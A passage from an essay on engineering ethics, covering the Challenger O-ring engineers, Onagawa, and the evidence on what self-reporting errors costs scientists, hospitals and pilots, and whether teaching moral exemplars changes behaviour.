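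Boisjoly was defending his own conduct in this paper, but others have made similar points. FlowingData's *A path for redesign as critique in visualization* (2015) quotes Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg, who note that Tufte already knew the answer and which variables mattered. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *On the Challenger Disaster* (2017), a teaching page, also finds flaws in the scatterplot, including a pattern inferred from very few points. It argues that a bad decision process can cause good analysis to be ignored.

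The engineers' charts were hurried and hard to follow, and even Robison and colleagues accept that the engineers could have done better. But the same charts had persuaded Lund and Kilminster earlier that evening. A better chart might have helped Lund hold his position, though the engineers would still have had to extrapolate from 53°F down to 29°F for people who were asking for proof. Tufte's criticism applies more fairly to the two organisations, which had a year after the cold flight to collect the temperatures.

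### What happened to the two men

Thiokol's lawyers advised the witnesses to answer the commission with yes or no and to volunteer nothing. Boisjoly, McDonald and Thompson ignored this advice, and Boisjoly handed a commissioner a packet of his memos. He describes the consequences in the Online Ethics Center's *Post-Disaster Treatment*. The company named him coordinator of the seal redesign, but a senior executive had secretly ordered that he be kept away from NASA. The same executive scolded him for making the company's problems public. Boisjoly stopped work in July 1986 and later went on long-term disability at 60% of his salary.

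Boisjoly sued Thiokol for a billion dollars and NASA for ten million, partly for what he calls his "ruined career" in *Accountability*. In 1988 the American Association for the Advancement of Science gave him its award for scientific freedom and responsibility. He became a forensic engineer and gave more than 550 lectures, many of them on ethics.

Thiokol demoted McDonald after he testified. LAist's *Remembering Allan McDonald* reports that Edward Markey, a congressman from Massachusetts, introduced a resolution threatening to bar the company from future NASA contracts. Thiokol then reinstated him. Chapman University says this happened "by an act of Congress", but the threat seems to have been enough. LAist says the company made McDonald a vice-president in charge of redesigning the joints, whereas Boisjoly, writing within about two years, insisted that McDonald had only got his old job back.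 A guide to McDonald's papers at the Online Archive of California confirms that he became a vice-president, so the promotion may have come later. McDonald doubted that he would have kept any job there without the commission and Congress.

### An engineer who prevailed

Yanosuke Hirai is the usual example of an engineer who won this kind of argument. A former vice-president of Tohoku Electric, a Japanese power company, he helped plan its nuclear plant at Onagawa, on the north-east coast, in the late 1960s. The company's survey of past tsunamis suggested a wave of about 3 metres. By the usual account, others thought ground 12 metres above the sea would be ample, but Hirai insisted on nearly 15 because he knew of an enormous tsunami in 869. The company built the plant at 14.8 metres.

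In March 2011 an earthquake lowered the site by about a metre, and a tsunami of about 13 metres followed. The water stopped about 80 centimetres below the main ground level. Some seawater got into the basement of one reactor building, but all three reactors shut down safely. If the site had been built at 12 metres, it would have been about 2 metres under water after the ground sank.

The heights of the ground and the wave are well documented, but Hirai's role is not. A committee that included outside experts chose the ground level. The story that he alone held out against the rest comes mainly from former colleagues, who told it to journalists after the disaster. Hirai had died in 1986, and no published minutes of the debate seem to exist. He very probably argued for the higher site, but it is uncertain how much opposition he faced or whether the committee would have chosen it without him.

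### Does it matter that they failed?

Readers may be inclined to rank Hirai above Boisjoly because Hirai's plant survived and Boisjoly's shuttle did not. This inclination reflects a puzzle that the philosophers Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel named "moral luck" in 1976. Most people accept that a person deserves praise or blame only for what they could control, yet they judge a careless driver who kills a child much more harshly than an equally careless driver whose road happened to be empty.

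Anyone who holds firmly to the principle of control has to disregard the outcome. Boisjoly controlled what he noticed, what he wrote and how hard he argued, but not Mason's vote or the weather. On that principle, if he acted as well as an engineer who prevailed, he is equally exemplary. Robison and colleagues rely on the same principle when they say that people should not be held morally responsible for what they could not reasonably be expected to prevent.

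Luck also shaped the reputations of the engineers who were proved right. A wave a metre higher would have flooded Onagawa, and without a tsunami Hirai might have been remembered for wasting money on a higher site. If the seals had held on 28 January, Boisjoly's advice would have been just as sound, but few people would have heard of him. Textbooks seldom include engineers who correctly opposed a risk when the failure they feared did not happen, so luck also affects which exemplars students learn about.

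When little else is known, as with Hirai, results can still be useful evidence of how well someone acted. His reputation depends heavily on the 2011 tsunami. Results are hardly needed to judge Boisjoly, because the commission's transcripts record what he did almost hour by hour.

Some would object that an exemplar should also be effective. Engineers have a duty to protect the public, and a correct judgment kept in a private notebook protects nobody. Students who hear only of brave engineers who lost may also conclude that resistance is pointless. Appealing to moral luck does not fully answer this objection, because effectiveness depends partly on skill. An engineer can learn to make a clearer case and to find out who else has the power to stop a launch.

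By that standard, the engineers left one thing undone. After Kilminster read out the new recommendation, a NASA manager asked whether anyone on the line had further comments, and nobody spoke, including Boisjoly, who was still in the room. He testified that managers had the right to decide once they had heard the engineers, and that he felt he had done all he could. Under today's NSPE code, the engineers would also have had to take the matter to another authority. Hardy and the director of Marshall both said later that they would have opposed the launch if they had known how strongly the engineers still objected. The launch director said he would not have launched if he had known of the 53-degree advice. All three had reason to say so afterwards, and their claims cannot be tested.

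Contradicting one's own vice-president in front of the company's main customer would have taken great courage and might have changed nothing. McDonald came closest, because he kept arguing with NASA's managers after his company had given its answer. He is the better model for the last hour of that night, though Boisjoly is for the six months before it. Ebeling, who had raised the alarm that afternoon but said little on the call, told a television interviewer ten years later that he should have done more.

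## What made their conduct possible?

LeMessurier, Kelsey, Boisjoly and McDonald all spoke up, but only LeMessurier and Kelsey got what they asked for. Their circumstances explain the difference better than courage does, because Boisjoly and McDonald, the two Thiokol engineers, seem to have been at least as brave. The table compares the four people on seven conditions. The conditions come from these cases, not from a published theory, and someone else could reasonably divide them differently.

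| Condition | LeMessurier | Kelsey | Boisjoly | McDonald |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the danger | Had detailed figures, which engineers later disputed | Knew of nerve damage and missing evidence, but not of birth defects | Knew that cold slowed the seals, but could not quantify the risk | Had the same evidence as Boisjoly, and also worried about ice and rough seas |
| Authority to stop or fix it | Could design a repair, but needed the owner and the city | Could hold up the application with her own signature | Could only advise | Could refuse to sign, but a superior could sign instead |
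| A default rule that favours caution | No: people stayed in the tower unless somebody acted | Mostly: Merrell had to prove safety, but 60 days of silence meant approval | By custom, but not that night | By custom, but not that night |
| Backing from others | The architect, Robertson, the bank's chairman and city officials | Her supervisors and two fellow reviewers | Other engineers, but not the managers who decided | The engineers in Utah, but nobody senior |
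| A workable remedy | Weld plates over the joints | Ask for better studies | Wait for warmer weather | Wait for warmer weather |
| A bearable personal cost | Expected ruin, but insurance paid the settlement | Faced complaints and pressure, but kept her job | Lost his role and stopped work within months | Lost his staff, then regained his position |
| An outside body that can be told | The city's building department | She worked for it | Only NASA that night; a presidential commission later | Only NASA that night; a presidential commission later |

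### Defaults, signatures and remedies

Kelsey blocked thalidomide's approval even though she knew less about its danger than the others knew about the dangers in their cases. She could do so mostly because the default rule required her only to tell Merrell before each deadline what was missing, not to decide whether the drug was safe. Timing also helped, because a reviewer's doubts had the most effect before approval. In her memoir for the FDA, she recalled that withdrawing a drug afterward was "quite a tedious procedure".

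How much a person needs to know seems to depend heavily on what will happen if nobody is convinced. Boisjoly had seen the blackened grease himself, but NASA wanted numbers, and he could reply only that the cold was "away from goodness" in the data he had. That doubt would have been enough to hold up a drug application, but it could not prove that a rocket would fail. LeMessurier couldn't rely on inaction either, because the tower would stay full of people until somebody acted. Unlike Boisjoly, he had a figure that a banker could understand, one chance in sixteen each year.

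McDonald's refusal to sign failed for the simpler reason that nobody needed his signature. Mulloy took Thiokol's recommendations from Kilminster, who had already signed the boosters' certificate of flight readiness on 9 January. Hardy had said he would not launch against Thiokol's advice, which gave the company a veto that night, but Kilminster spoke for the company, so McDonald could not use the veto himself.

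In principle, Merrell could have got around Kelsey's signature almost as easily. The company asked for a different reviewer, and Smith could presumably have appointed one. Her authority depended on his willingness to leave the file with her. If Smith had behaved like Mason, she might have lost the file by January 1961, and few people would know her name. The FDA later changed this arrangement, and by the time Kelsey wrote her memoir, division directors signed the letters.

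LeMessurier headed his own firm, so nobody there could overrule him. He could also propose a repair when he disclosed the flaw. According to Morgenstern, he had already worked out before he met Reed that welders could work at night inside small plywood enclosures without damaging the tenants' offices. His estimate of a million dollars was less than 1% of the $175 million the tower had cost, and even the $8 million that Nusbaum remembered was under 5%. The bank owned the building and would have had to answer for a collapse, so it had strong reason to accept the repair.

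Once Citicorp accepted LeMessurier's repair plan, it used its power to help him. When the telephone company was slow to install the lines for the strain gauges, Wriston rang the president of AT&T, and the lines went in the next morning. Thiokol's engineers also had a powerful customer, NASA, but its managers pushed against their recommendation to delay the launch.

Boisjoly's remedy would have affected more than one launch. Waiting for a warmer day seems even easier than LeMessurier's remedy, but a 53-degree minimum would have applied to later launches too, and The Salt Lake Tribune (2021) reports that NASA had planned a record 15 missions for 1986. The engineers really wanted a better joint, which would have meant a far longer delay, since the shuttles did not fly with redesigned joints until 1988. NASA's managers may have resisted the warning partly because they foresaw these delays.

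### Who else could they tell?

LeMessurier could go to the city, and Kelsey worked for the public body that had to give approval. For Thiokol's engineers the outside check was NASA, but the NASA managers on the call were disputing their advice and also controlled what their own superiors heard. According to testimony to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, the warning stopped with those managers. A deputy at Marshall had suggested that afternoon that they alert Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme's manager at the Johnson Space Center, but Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's boss, decided not to.

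Mulloy spoke to Aldrich by telephone about 15 minutes after the teleconference ended. He discussed the ships that were to recover the boosters but didn't mention the argument about the seals, which he regarded as settled at his own level. Donald Kutyna, an Air Force general on the commission, objected that if he had just argued with Boeing for two hours about whether a wing would fall off, he would at least mention it to the pilot.

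McDonald found a more receptive audience twelve days after the disaster. According to LAist, he was sitting at the back of a closed hearing when a NASA official said that Thiokol had had some concerns but had approved the launch. McDonald raised his hand and said that the company had recommended in writing against launching below 53°F. William Rogers, the chairman, asked him to come down to the floor and repeat it. His statement redirected the investigation and gave him allies whom his employer could not ignore.

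### Could they afford it?

Personal consequences are harder to compare, because only those a person expects can influence the decision. McDonald's later promotion and LeMessurier's lower insurance premium cannot explain why they acted. Both men expected to lose their careers, and McDonald had a wife and four children, so engineers can evidently act this way despite expecting serious consequences.

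A second income in the family may have helped Kelsey. When she joined the FDA, she also had a job offer from the National Institutes of Health, and her husband took a post there. She admitted to getting "cold feet" earlier at the thought of being the family's only earner. If Merrell had managed to have her removed, the family would still have had his income. She was also new to the FDA and, unlike others there who had got on well with Murray, had no friendly working relationship with him to protect.

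Even at the time, people disputed what the Thiokol engineers had suffered. The Los Angeles Times article *Engineers Who Fought Launch Given New Jobs* reports McDonald's testimony in May 1986 that he had not been demoted: "They just took my people away and gave me a more menial job". A Thiokol vice-president insisted that the company had changed many duties but demoted nobody. The change of duties may have mattered more to McDonald than his job title.

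### The case for character

These conditions explain fairly well who prevailed, but they explain less well who spoke up. About ten engineers were in the room in Utah during Thiokol's half-hour break, all with the same managers, evidence and burden of proof. Boisjoly testified that only he and Thompson kept vigorously opposing the launch. Something about the two men must have made a difference, though it need not have been courage. Both had worked closely on the seals, so they may have been surer of the danger than their colleagues.

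McDonald's resistance was also less steady than people tend to remember. Mulloy and Hardy both testified that, just before the break, McDonald urged Kilminster to consider that the back-up ring would be in position to seal. Hardy took this as an argument for launching. Both witnesses had an interest in spreading the responsibility, but they agreed on the substance of what McDonald said.

The most direct evidence about the character of exemplars comes from computing. Chuck Huff, a psychologist at St. Olaf College in Minnesota, and his colleagues interviewed people whom experts regarded as moral exemplars in that profession. Huff and Rogerson, in *Craft and Reform in Moral Exemplars in Computing*, explain how they chose them. In November 2002 a panel of seven specialists in computer ethics agreed on four criteria:

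- a sustained commitment to moral ideals, or sustained evidence of virtue, in computing;
- a tendency to make decisions in line with those ideals;
- a willingness to risk one's own interests for them;
- a tendency to inspire other professionals to act morally.

The panel considered people in Britain, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden, and any member could remove a name by objecting. This produced 63 nominees. The researchers contacted 35 and interviewed 24, nine of them women. The interviewees included Alan Newell, whose laboratory did early work on predictive spelling for disabled people, and Stephanie Shirley, who brought many women into the software business.

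Huff (2008), in *Good Computing*, describes interviews of about three hours, in which each person told 19 to 30 stories about their working life and took a personality test. The researchers scored the stories for features such as social support, harm to victims and designing for users, and found two broad types of people. Helpers, whom Huff calls craftspeople, concentrated on what users needed, treated obstacles as puzzles and were mostly cheerful about their work. Reformers wanted to change organisations or the whole industry, saw obstacles as opposition from people with other interests, and often felt less effective. There were more pure craftspeople than pure reformers, and many people were a mix of both. Huff and Barnard (2010), in *Good Computing*, add that there are almost certainly more than two types.

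LeMessurier and Kelsey both behaved rather like craftspeople. He had repairs done at night behind plywood because the offices were occupied, and she treated pressure from drug companies as part of the job. Boisjoly's complaints about management in 1985 sound more like a reformer's.

Most of the 24 people interviewed had deliberately built a network of support, and almost all named many people who had influenced them. The few who did not were the gloomiest about their work. None thought of themselves as morally extraordinary.

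*Toward a Pedagogy of Ethical Practice* (Huff and Furchert, 2014) reports that no interviewee mentioned a code of ethics, even when asked directly about principles, although some had helped to write one. The paper's explanation is that good conduct had become a practised skill, so they no longer needed to look up the principle behind it. Boisjoly learned a similarly practical standard from a senior colleague. According to LibreTexts' *Moral Exemplars in Business and Professional Ethics*, when he asked whether to sign off on a mediocre design, the colleague asked whether he would be comfortable with his wife or child using the product.

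Huff, Barnard and Frey (2008), in *Good computing*, built a model with four parts from this work and from earlier psychology:

- **Personality** means fairly stable traits. The 24 were more extraverted, agreeable and open to experience than national norms, and less neurotic.
- **Moral commitment** is how far a person has made moral aims part of who they are, so that acting against them feels like acting against oneself.
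- **Surroundings**, which the model calls moral ecology, are the values and procedures of the groups a person belongs to. People can join, leave or change these groups.
- **Skills** include seeing a problem from other people's positions, finding solutions within tight limits, arguing from evidence and persevering when plans go wrong.

Huff thinks teachers can influence skills most and personality least. The model is largely compatible with the seven conditions, because surroundings include backing and default rules, and skills help a person find a workable remedy. It mainly adds moral commitment.

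LeMessurier's account shows how hard it is to separate commitment from circumstances. Huff and Furchert (2016), in *Embracing the complexity of moral action*, note that exemplars often feel they "must" do the moral thing, and LeMessurier felt he had no choice. But he also recalled that he almost thanked God for making the problem "so sharply defined", and a vaguer danger would have given him more room for excuses.

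Huff and Furchert went further in their 2023 book, *Taking Moral Action*, arguing that "Virtues are not what make us virtuous". In their view, a word such as "courage" describes how someone typically behaves, while the causes of that behaviour are more specific, such as values, commitments and habits of sizing up a situation. Miller (2025), in a review with the same title, calls this a false choice because a virtue could simply be a cluster of such things. Miller seems right that people can keep using words like "courage", but calling Boisjoly courageous explains little until someone can say which commitments or habits he had that the quieter engineers lacked.

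### What famous cases leave out

Huff's study cannot settle that, because it had no comparison group of ordinary computing professionals. Successful people may be more extraverted than the national average whether or not they are especially moral, and a panel is more likely to have heard of extraverts. Extraversion had a correlation of 0.45 with being a reformer, but with only 24 people the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.06 to 0.72. Simon Rogerson sat on the selection panel, worked on the project and was himself one of the exemplars. He may well have deserved to be chosen, but the overlap suggests that the study drew on a small circle of people.

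Huff and Rogerson found roughly equal numbers of exemplars in universities and industry, and took this as a sign that pressure in neither sector drives principled people out. That does not follow, because the panel was looking for people who had kept their principles. Anyone who had given in or left the profession in disgust was unlikely to be nominated.

Engineering's exemplars were selected much less carefully. According to 99% Invisible, the Citicorp story stayed secret until Morgenstern overheard it at a party. Kelsey became famous because a senator's staff needed a heroine, and the Thiokol engineers became famous because seven people died. LibreTexts points out that exemplars in business and engineering tend to escape publicity because they prevent the disasters that would attract it. Given what LeMessurier told the press, a panel that rejected candidates on a single objection might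 have rejected him.

Silent failures are even harder to find. An engineer who discovers a flaw and says nothing leaves no story behind if no storm exposes it, and neither does one whose employer quietly buries a report. An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose 100 engineers each find a dangerous flaw, and half of them have supportive managers. Support has no effect on whether they speak up, so 25 in each group do. Supportive managers get the flaws fixed, and five of the 25 stories eventually become public. The other managers bury the reports, and only one of the 25 comes out, after an accident. A textbook author would find five exemplars with good managers and one without, and could easily conclude that good managers make engineers speak up, even though support made no difference in this example.

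Four cases are also too few to separate the causes, and they cover only three episodes because Boisjoly and McDonald took part in the same events. Even if each of the seven conditions were simply present or absent, there would be 128 possible combinations. LeMessurier and Kelsey both had some authority, strong backing and a public body to act through, so their success cannot show which of these mattered most.

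The list may also be missing a condition, time, which may have mattered as much as any of the seven. Kelsey recalled that she was "not swamped with too much work at first", and she had more than a year to keep asking for evidence, while Thiokol's engineers had one evening.

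## What does it cost to report one's own error?

LeMessurier expected disclosure to ruin him, and it did not, but his experience is little guide to what would happen to other people. Nobody seems to have followed a large group of engineers who reported their own mistakes. Researchers have measured the consequences of reporting errors in science and medicine, and aviation regulators have tried to make them less severe by promising in advance not to punish certain errors.

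### Scientists who retract their own papers

A retraction is a journal's declaration that readers should no longer rely on a paper. *The Retraction Penalty* (Lu, Jin and colleagues, 2013) examined 1,423 retractions in the Web of Science, a large index of journals. In 312 of them (22%), the authors had reported the problem themselves.

The researchers wanted to know whether a retraction also damages an author's other work. They excluded authors with several retractions, which left 667 retracted papers by 1,737 authors, who had 45,039 earlier papers between them. They matched earlier papers with others from the same field and year that had been cited at the same rate, then compared the two groups after the retraction.

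The retracted papers lost more than 80% of their yearly citations in the long run, whoever had reported the problem. If the authors had not reported the error themselves, citations to each of their earlier papers also fell, by 4.7% in the first two years and by 12.5% after five years or more, with an average loss of 6.9%. The earlier papers had no detectable loss if the authors had reported the error.

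The average author had about 26 earlier papers, so the 6.9% loss added up to 2.36 citations a year across them, nearly as many as the 2.88 that the retracted paper lost.

Lu and colleagues admit that self-reported errors may be more innocent. Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger (2017), in *The Career Effects of Scandal*, sorted retractions by cause instead. Scientists who had a paper retracted lost about 10% of the citations to their earlier work. Eminent scientists lost more than their less distinguished peers after misconduct, but eminence made no detectable difference after an honest mistake. The scientific community therefore seems to distinguish error from fraud, but this doesn't show that honest error carries no penalty.

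Scientists may also misjudge how much admitting an error would harm their reputation. Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015), in *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, gave scenarios to 281 published scientists, mostly psychologists, recruited through social media and mailing lists. About half imagined that another laboratory had failed to repeat one of their own findings, and the rest imagined this happening to someone else. The original scientist admitted the mistake online in some versions and stood by the result in others.

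On a scale from 1 to 5, where higher numbers mean more damage, people who predicted what other scientists would think of them expected reputational damage of 2.87. People who described their own reactions to another scientist rated the damage at 2.24. The first group seems to have overestimated the damage, but the second may have been kinder in a questionnaire than they would be on a hiring committee.

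The study's results on admitting error offer weaker reassurance than its reputation might suggest. Respondents judged a colleague who admitted an error less harshly than one who did not (2.09 against 2.38). But they expected an admission to make almost no difference to their own reputation, so they were not especially afraid of making one. Only one of five tests, on suspicion of a scientist's other work, found that they misjudged the effect of an admission.

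The scenarios also began after another laboratory had published the failed replication. Conceding at that point is easier than announcing an error that nobody has noticed. *The Reproducibility Movement in Psychology* cites a survey of Americans as a sign that scientists' fears about failed replications may be well-founded after all.

### Hospitals that admit mistakes

American hospitals used to tell doctors to say as little as possible after an error, because a patient could use an admission in court. In July 2001, the University of Michigan Health System began investigating each claim and, if it found an error, admitting fault and offering compensation. If it found none, it explained why and defended itself.

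Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues (2010), in *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation*, studied 1,131 claims from July 1995 to September 2007.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims per month, per 100,000 patient encounters | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits per month, per 100,000 patient encounters | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |
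| Average cost of a lawsuit | $405,921 | $228,308 |
| Share of closed claims that led to compensation | 50.5% | 42.8% |

The hospital's total liability costs fell by 59% as a share of its revenue. Incident reports from staff rose from 2,660 in the 2001 financial year to 15,650 in 2008, so the new openness evidently did not deter them from reporting. But reporting had already risen sharply in the late 1990s, before the programme began.

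The study had no control group. Michigan had restricted malpractice suits in 1994, and claims were declining across the state in the later years of the study. Actual costs were about 39% below what the hospital's actuaries had forecast from its earlier record, which is helpful but depends on the forecast being good. Kachalia and colleagues cautiously concluded that a hospital can admit errors and offer compensation without raising its liability costs.

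Individual doctors also had less to fear at Michigan than elsewhere. The hospital usually settled in its own name, so the national database of malpractice payments rarely listed the person who had made the mistake. The figures therefore measure what disclosure cost an institution that protected its staff.

Later studies added comparison hospitals. *Effects Of A Communication-And-Resolution Program On Hospitals’ Malpractice Claims And Costs* (Kachalia, Sands and colleagues, 2018) covers four Massachusetts hospitals with a similar programme. Trends in new claims and legal defence costs improved at some of the hospitals and worsened at none.

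LeCraw, Montanera and Mroz (2023), in *Reassessing the Effects of a Communication-and-Resolution Program on Hospitals’ Malpractice Claims*, reworked the published figures and disputed both findings. Their main objection is that the original team made the common mistake of treating a statistically insignificant change as no change. At one large hospital, the quarterly trend in defence costs improved by 0.131, which was statistically significant. At the comparison hospitals it improved by 0.058, which just missed significance. The difference between the two is 0.073, with a standard error of 0.064, so it could easily be chance. None of the six measures they tested this way showed a significant improvement.

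They also calculated that compensation costs at that hospital roughly tripled relative to the comparison hospitals when the programme began. Costs might well jump like this when a hospital starts offering money to patients who have not asked for it. In September 2023, the journal that published LeCraw and colleagues also published a reply from four members of the original team.

LeCraw does not oppose disclosure. She has studied a programme at Erlanger, a hospital in Tennessee, and told Insurance Journal (2018) that 43% of the errors explained to patients there ended with an apology alone, though 60% of those patients had lawyers. *Medical apology laws don’t reduce malpractice lawsuits* (Lesaca, 2026) describes a 2025 study from Tennessee in which a hospital's claims fell by 42% and its defence costs by 58%, compared with the rest of the state. This study is better designed than Michigan's,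 but it covers only one hospital, which chose to take part.

An apology without the rest of the programme may even increase the legal risk. Most American states have passed laws that stop courts from treating a doctor's expression of sympathy as evidence. Lesaca reports that a 2019 analysis in the *Stanford Law Review* found that doctors other than surgeons faced more lawsuits and higher payments after such laws passed. The likely reason is that patients can learn from an apology about a mistake they had not suspected, and anyone who discloses a hidden error takes the same risk.

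A 2026 review that Lesaca also describes found, on limited evidence, that full programmes either reduced costs, lawsuits and settlement amounts or left them unchanged. Benjamin and Gallagher (2026), in *Responding to harm with compassion, accountability, and transparency*, reach a similar view, although Benjamin helped to write the disputed Massachusetts study. They report that fear of litigation still keeps information from patients. The US government's health insurance agency now requires hospitals to state whether they have such a programme. Admitting errors will probably not bankrupt a hospital, but promises of large savings go beyond the evidence.

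### A bargain with pilots

Pilots who report their own mistakes can avoid some penalties under a programme that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started in 1975. NASA, rather than the FAA, receives the reports, removes the names and sends each reporter a stamped receipt. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), NASA has never breached reporters' confidentiality.

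If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it can still investigate and record a finding against the pilot. But it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
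- The person can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

NASA passes reports of crimes to the Department of Justice and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the accident investigators and the FAA, with the names still attached, so the programme doesn't protect a pilot who has already caused a crash. It is meant mainly for near misses and small violations, when nobody has yet been hurt and an early warning is most useful.

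The first condition can be stricter than it sounds. Shackelford's *Proving inadvertence to support an ASRP waiver of sanction*, a law firm's commentary, describes a pilot who lost the waiver because a judge ruled that the conduct was neither deliberate nor inadvertent. The National Transportation Safety Board upheld the decision. Pilots who cannot predict such rulings have less reason to rely on the promise of a waiver.

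The waiver also covers only the FAA's own penalties, so an employer could still dismiss the pilot. Under a similar arrangement for companies, the FAA may forgo fines when they disclose and correct their own violations (FAA, 2009). NASA removes reporters' names, which makes the programme more attractive to use but prevents researchers from following reporters' careers to see how reporting affected them.

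### Structural engineers

Britain's structural engineers adopted the confidential part of this arrangement. In 2005 they launched Confidential Reporting on Structural Safety, or CROSS, which now stands for Collaborative Reporting for Safer Structures. Engineers report flaws and near misses to CROSS. Staff remove details that would identify people, firms and projects, a panel of experts adds comments, and CROSS publishes the result publicly.

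CROSS is not a regulator, so it cannot waive penalties as the FAA does. It mainly lets people share a lesson without publicly admitting a mistake. LeMessurier could have used something like it after the repair, although engineers in New York would probably have recognised his tower.

The engineering firm Arup shared, under its own name, what it learned from the swaying of London's Millennium Bridge. Arup had engineered the footbridge, which opened over the Thames on 10 June 2000 and swayed sideways so much under the crowds that it closed two days later. Arup's engineers then tested it with groups of people walking across.

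They found that the crowd and the bridge were reinforcing each other's movement. Walking pushes a deck slightly from side to side. When the deck starts to move, people adjust their steps to keep their balance, and many end up pushing in time with it. Each walker's sideways push grew roughly in proportion to the deck's speed, so each extra person cancelled a little of the bridge's natural damping. On one span the movement stayed small until about 160 people were walking, and then it grew rapidly.

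In November 2001, Arup published the measurements and a formula for the critical number of walkers in *The Structural Engineer*. The article, *The London Millennium Footbridge* by Dallard, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, pointed out that bridges of quite different designs had swayed in the same way. A Japanese team had described one such bridge in 1993, but the design codes did not cover the problem. The Millennium Bridge reopened in February 2002 after Arup added dozens of dampers, at a cost of about £5 million.

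Arup had less to lose by speaking than LeMessurier did. Thousands of people had felt the bridge move, so the firm could not hide the fault, and its mistake looked more forgivable because the explanation applied to many other bridges. But Arup could have fixed the bridge and kept the data to itself. It published within eighteen months, before the repair was complete, while LeMessurier kept his lesson from the profession for seventeen years.

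### Who chooses to disclose

People who choose to report an error may differ from those who don't in ways that also affect the penalty. Their errors may be more innocent or easier to fix, or they may have secure jobs, good insurance or a forgiving employer. If so, they would have suffered less anyway, and a simple comparison of the two groups overstates how much disclosure reduces the penalty.

Authors who report their own errors may lose fewer citations after a retraction because fewer of their retractions involve misconduct. Suppose that misconduct reduces citations to an author's earlier work by 10% and honest error has no effect, whoever reports it. If 69% of the retractions that authors did not report involved misconduct, that group would lose 6.9% of those citations on average, which is the figure Lu and colleagues found. If the self-reported retractions were all honest errors, that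 group would lose none. The data would look much as they do, even though self-reporting had no effect. A fairer test would compare honest errors that authors reported with equally serious honest errors that other people exposed.

Hospitals also choose whether to adopt a disclosure programme. At the large Massachusetts hospital that LeCraw and colleagues re-examined, three of the six measures were already improving significantly faster than at the comparison hospitals before the programme began. A well-run hospital may be more likely both to admit errors and to prevent them. Stanford Health Policy's *In patient injury cases, revealing facts & offering apology* summarises another Massachusetts study, in which only 5% of 989 cases led to claims or lawsuits, but all the cases came from six hospitals that had volunteered to be open about errors.

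The retraction study also leaves out people who kept quiet, were never found out and so suffered no penalty. They are the relevant comparison for someone tempted to stay silent. The citation figures give a rough idea of the temptation. An author who reports an error loses about 2.88 citations a year from the retracted paper. One who stays silent loses nothing unless the error is discovered, and then loses about 5.24 a year, counting the damage to earlier papers. Reporting therefore loses fewer citations on average only if the chance of discovery is above 55%. Using the larger damage to earlier papers after five years lowers that threshold to about 35%, but many errors probably have a much smaller chance of being discovered. For those errors, reporting probably leaves a scientist worse off than silence would.

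## Does teaching exemplars change how people behave?

Reporting an error can leave a person worse off than keeping quiet, so self-interest alone often won't make engineers do it. Teachers who present LeMessurier or Kelsey as models hope that admiration will be a stronger motive. Psychologists have tested parts of this idea, but mostly with students, and on conduct that requires far less sacrifice than admitting a fault in a skyscraper.

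### Learning virtue through admiration

In *Moral exemplars in theory and practice*, the philosopher Linda Zagzebski (2013) bases a moral theory on admiration. She starts from good people, whereas many theories start from rules, results or a list of virtues and then work out who counts as a good person. She in effect points to someone such as Confucius and defines a good person as anyone like that. A virtue is then a trait that people admire in such a person, even after reflection.

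Zagzebski's 2017 book *Exemplarist Moral Theory* explains that the method comes from the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam. People could point to water and talk about it long before chemists knew what it was made of. Zagzebski thinks people can likewise recognise good people first and learn later what makes them good, by studying their lives. Stories are therefore central to her theory, as is empirical research like Huff's interviews.

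On this view, moral education works the same way. A student admires Kelsey, wants to be like her and begins to act as she did. Critics have questioned both the admiration and the step from admiring to acting.

People can admire the wrong person. *On the Limitations of Moral Exemplarism* argues that a society's norms shape what its members find admirable, so admiration varies between cultures and periods. Carter and Claussen's interviews contain a small example. The famous people whom first-year engineering students most often named as moral exemplars were George Washington (five mentions), Abraham Lincoln (four) and Elon Musk (three). All three mentions of Musk came from students at the same engineering-focused university. Carter and Claussen add that perceptions of Musk have shifted since those interviews, and that public figures can present a cleaned-up version of themselves.

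Zagzebski answers that people should trust admiration only after reflecting on it. According to the Gifford Archives review of her 2015 lectures, she thinks an emotion can fail to fit its object, as when someone gets angry at a person for being kind. But reflection can take a long time to start. Seven years passed between Morgenstern's article and Kremer's challenge to the praise for LeMessurier.

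Even well-placed admiration may not lead to imitation. Archer (2019), in *Admiration and Motivation*, argues that admiration moves people to promote the value they see in someone, which need not involve copying them. A person who admires Kelsey might instead support a well-funded drug regulator. This account seems to suit engineering well, since few engineers will ever find a fatal flaw in a tower. Grigoletto (2018) similarly distinguishes strict copying from inference. An engineer can infer from LeMessurier's case that bad news should reach the owner quickly, without copying what he told the press.

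According to *Beyond admiration*, a 2024 critique of Zagzebski, Aristotle considered emulation partly painful because it includes distress at lacking what the other person has. A student who merely enjoys an inspiring lecture may not feel enough discomfort to change.

Praise may also mislead people about what is normal. Anderson et al. (2024), in *Praise is for actions that are neither expected nor required*, found in several studies that people took praise for a moral act as a sign that the act was uncommon and not required. They then judged others less likely to do it. In another of the studies, people generally expected praise to encourage a behaviour, so the two effects may compete. The researchers measured what people inferred, not what they did. Still, a teacher who praises LeMessurier for admitting an error risks suggesting that engineers may choose whether to admit theirs, when the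 NSPE code requires them to.

### Attainable and extraordinary examples

Han, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Attainable and Relevant Moral Exemplars Are More Effective than Extraordinary Exemplars*, tested whether students are more likely to imitate people whose conduct seems attainable. They randomly divided 59 undergraduates in the Seoul area into three groups. Two groups read students' stories about their own volunteering, with only the hours changed between versions. In one story, a student tutored disadvantaged children for an hour a week in the attainable version and about fifteen hours a week in the extraordinary version. The third group read news reports on neutral subjects such as baseball.

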